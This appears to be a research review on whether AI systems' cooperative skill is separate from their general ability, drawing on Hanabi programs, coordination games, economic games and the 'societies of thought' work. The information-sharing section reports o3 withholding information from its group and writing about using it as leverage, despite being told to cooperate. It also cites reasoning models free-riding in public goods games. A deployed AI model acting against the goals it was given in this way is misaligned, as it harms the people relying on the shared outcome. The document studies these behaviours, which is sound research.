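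A system may score low on cooperation because it lacks the skill or because it tends not to cooperate even when it could. Only skill is relevant to whether social and general abilities are separable. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing the reasons not to cooperate. If all players share one payoff and a model still coordinates badly, it probably lacks the skill. If it starts cooperating once it gets a small bonus for doing so, it already had the skill.

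### Programs with one talent

The clearest examples of ability without social skill are programs built for a single task. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that a program beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search, and that AlphaFold predicts protein structures from complex statistical associations. Neither program can negotiate or keep a promise, but both are too narrow to show whether *general* ability comes with social skill.

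Programs that play Hanabi are more informative because Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints. Programs have usually learned the game through self-play, playing with copies of themselves. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), programs trained this way can reach superhuman scores but do badly with partners they have not trained with.

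Self-play produces private conventions, which can fail with an unfamiliar partner. In the card game Hanabi, the hint "blue" officially tells a player only which of their cards are blue. During training, a program may find that scores rise if "blue" also means "play your first card from the left". Its partner is a copy with the same habit, so the convention works every time and training reinforces it. Suppose a second program, trained separately, has learned to treat "blue" as a signal to discard that card. When the two play together, the first gives its usual hint and the second discards a card they needed. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such conventions "arbitrary handshakes".

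If a convention has two equally likely forms, two separately trained programs will learn the same form half the time. If their play depends on five such conventions, they will match on all five in only one of 32 pairings. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports that 30 separate training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi produced players with incompatible signals.

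Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed randomly relabelling the colours for one partner during training, which is possible because the rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike. This prevents the programs from relying on a trick that depends on the word "blue", because the partner may see "red" instead. Programs trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners and, in preliminary results, with people. A later method, off-belief learning, trains a program to interpret past moves as if a fixed strategy had produced them, which keeps it from reading private meanings into a hint. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes these methods and a 2025 challenge that tests programs with simulated human partners built from games people had played online.

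Hanabi programs show, in a narrow case, that an AI system can have some cooperative skill without general ability. They also show that cooperating with a familiar partner is a partly separate skill from cooperating with a stranger. A program can play very well with a familiar partner but badly with a stranger, and a change in training can improve its play with strangers.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

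Language models are a better test because they are far more general. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play simple cooperative games with partners they could not consult beforehand. In one game, Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light as a signal for free, or sacrifice 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

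Nothing links the light to one animal rather than the other. If Bob interprets it as Alice intended with probability *p*, the pair can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the light is better only if *p* is above 75%. With a stranger, *p* is presumably about 50%, so the light's expected score is zero.

Several leading models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "light on" to be the natural signal for a dog. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. Leaving the wall in place would have been sensible if GPT-5.2 had consistently used the light to distinguish cats from dogs, but it turned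 the light on whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

Unwillingness can't explain these failures, because the players share every point and were told to do well with unfamiliar partners. The failures are therefore good evidence of high general ability with poor cooperative skill, at least in this kind of problem. Two weaker models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, but their success was too fragile to make them a clear case of the reverse. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, both models removed the wall less often, although the payoffs had not changed.

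The evidence from newer models is inconclusive. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often when given more reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. Results also vary between games. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine games, but models matched human players in a game where partners have to infer what a hint implies.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models in the cat-and-dog game consistently remove the wall. It reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it worsened performance in games that require partners to develop a convention as they play, because the models kept choosing the safe option. An instruction doesn't change the model, so cooperative performance can improve a lot without any change in general ability. Someone who thinks the two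 are inseparable could reply that the models already had the reasoning they needed and only failed to apply it.

### One factor behind the benchmarks

Across many AI models, test scores may share a common factor, as they do across people and, more controversially, across animal species.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in 591 models. The average correlation between its 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 for human ability tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. Later analyses of other benchmarks put this share at 75% for 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026) and 90% for 19 models (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

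These percentages depend on which tests the researchers choose. The 90% comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none of the 12 tests Ilić and Gignac used measures cooperation. A strong factor among such tests cannot show whether cooperative skill correlates with it.

Larger models tend to score higher on both social and general tests. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), larger models did better on tests of mentalising and of pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to have higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54). In an older analysis of 29 models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a "comprehension" factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of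 the number of parameters.

Differences in model size can produce a common factor even among abilities that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose scores in mathematics and mentalising each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about as strongly as two human ability tests do. Training data could have the same effect. A developer who collects more and better text will probably include more algebra and more conversation, which raises both scores. If the developer added only algebra, the scores might not rise together.

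Ilić and Gignac could not check this because too few developers disclose their training data. A more informative study would include tests of cooperation and compare models of similar size with different training. Even then, a correlation would show only that current developers improve both abilities together. It would be weak evidence about what would happen if someone tried to improve just one.

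*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closer to answering this question by comparing cooperation with general capability in eight models. Success at a cooperative task had a correlation of only 0.16 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent.

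### Failing to share when sharing is free

In the more useful part of their study, Yadav and colleagues try to separate skill from disposition. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play 20 rounds. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and has two tasks that require pieces other agents hold. Asking for a piece or sending one is free, and the sender keeps the piece. The researchers tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits.

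They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program sends all the requests, a model only has to answer them, so a poor result should mean that it is withholding information. When the program answers all the requests, a model only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a poor result should mean that it lacks competence. The figures are percentages of the number of tasks completed under perfect play:

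| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed, but it hardly helped anyone. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth 10% of a task, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed. This looks much more like a tendency to bargain than an inability to cooperate, so the gap between o3's capability and its cooperation is weak evidence that social and general skills are separate.

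The method has a flaw, though. Automating the requests should make the group's job easier, yet o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%. It probably wasn't trying to withhold information, since it had answered 95% of requests in ordinary play. Perhaps the number of automatic requests confused it. If so, the "requests automated" column also reflects how well a model handles many messages at once, and some of what the researchers call a cooperation failure may be a failure of skill.

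### Guarding one's own interest

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, if its partner defected once, GPT-4 always defected for the rest of the game.

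GPT-4 coordinated poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Suppose each earns 10 if they meet at their own favourite event, 7 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. Players who take turns average 8.5 each. A player who always chooses their own favourite while the partner alternates meets the partner only half the time and averages 5. People often settle on taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated. This lost it points, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure, and poor skill is the more natural explanation.

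That result is out of date. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination in the same kind of game, while the large model Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found much smaller differences in coordination, with rates from 0.62 to 0.85. But the coordination category included matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so its scores don't measure cooperative skill alone. The nine most advanced models also played only against fixed strategies.

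Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and depended more on the developer than on the model's size or reasoning ability. Over time, the rate rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models and fell from 50.3% to 6.3% in OpenAI's Mini models. Affonso attributes such differences to how developers train their models after the initial training on text. If so, developers can greatly change how cooperative a model is while its strategic skill stays about the same.

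Disposition may not be the whole story. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the partner gets nothing. One of the opponents was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, the scores are:

- always defecting: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14
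- always cooperating: 10 × 3 = 30
- cooperating until the last round, then defecting: 9 × 3 + 5 = 32

A selfish player who recognised a tit-for-tat opponent would cooperate for nine rounds, then defect in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like this across its games, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in under 3% of rounds at every stage, although against tit-for-tat it would lose more than half its possible points by doing so. It may have reasoned backwards from the known last round, or it may have failed to notice that its partner would reciprocate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), which invites exploitation and is hard to explain except as poor play. Researchers could test these explanations by telling a model what strategy its partner uses and seeing whether its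 choices change.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Some researchers have reported that models cooperate less when they reason before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the earlier models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1 in several economic games. The reasoning model cooperated less and was less willing to punish norm-breakers. They also had groups of four, in every combination of the two models, play a repeated public goods game. Reasoning models reduced their groups' cooperation and total earnings, even when they made up only some of the members. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, likewise found that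 reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, benefiting from others' contributions without making their own.

A public goods game gives each player a reason to free-ride. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and whatever they contribute is doubled and split equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 200. If one player keeps their points, the other three contribute 300, which becomes 600, and everyone receives 150. The free-rider still has the original 100 and so ends with 250. If nobody contributes, each ends with 100.

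In a single round, free-riding reflects a model's disposition to put its own payoff above the group's, rather than a failure to understand the game. Repeated play is harder to interpret, because a group of free-riders earns less than a group of contributors, and a skilled selfish player might contribute to keep the others contributing. The models that didn't do so could have lacked the skill, or they could have predicted that contributing would not influence anyone. Researchers could test this by instructing the same models to maximise the group's total. If the reasoning models then contributed as much as the others, the original difference would be due to their goals rather than their skill.

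Reasoning itself is also a doubtful explanation, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason first. Affonso's data allow a closer comparison, since they include two models with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within half a percentage point of each other. The standard versions also wrote some text while deciding, so this comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. Still, it gives no sign that thinking longer sharply reduces cooperation in general.

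### A debate inside one model

The best evidence that social and general abilities instead share mechanisms comes from Kim and colleagues, who claim that reasoning models simulate a debate among several voices. They cite the social brain hypothesis as one reason to expect this. Their most direct experiment used the Countdown game, in which a model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

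When Kim and colleagues amplified the model's feature for conversational surprise, its accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its reasoning contained more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one.

Suppressing the feature made the model's reasoning less conversational, but accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. If solving these problems depended on simulated conversation, accuracy should have fallen much further. However, the suppression was incomplete, so some of the conversation that mattered may have survived. The experiment suggests that conversational habits can help with arithmetic, but that the model keeps most of its accuracy when it uses them less.

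*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed and mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, points out that amplifying a feature could increase both conversation and accuracy through some unknown process, without either causing the other. It finds the training experiments more persuasive. After 40 steps on Countdown, the model first trained on dialogue solved 38% of problems, compared with 28% for the model first trained on monologue and 6% for the one trained on neither. Dialogue also gave a model a head start at learning to identify political misinformation, a quite different task. But in one of the two model families, the dialogue and monologue versions eventually reached almost the same accuracy, which suggests that dialogue speeds up learning in that family without raising the accuracy it can reach.

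The review adds that the voices may be only useful patterns of speech, or the result of combining several hypotheses in one text. Some researchers doubt that reasoning text reveals much about how a model reaches its answers. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text without reducing performance on a formal reasoning task. In another study, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that producing reasoning text improves results, but says the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the critical research because it used obsolete models. These doubts apply to both Kim and colleagues' voices and o3's private notes about leverage, but o3's response to the bonus is evidence of its disposition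 regardless of what it wrote.

Researchers could use Kim and colleagues' methods to test more directly than before whether social and general abilities are separable. They could amplify or suppress the same conversational feature while a model plays the cat-and-dog game with a stranger and, in a separate test, while it solves arithmetic problems. If both scores rose and fell together, the two abilities would appear to share at least some mechanisms. If arithmetic improved and coordination did not, a single internal change would have separated the two abilities in that model.
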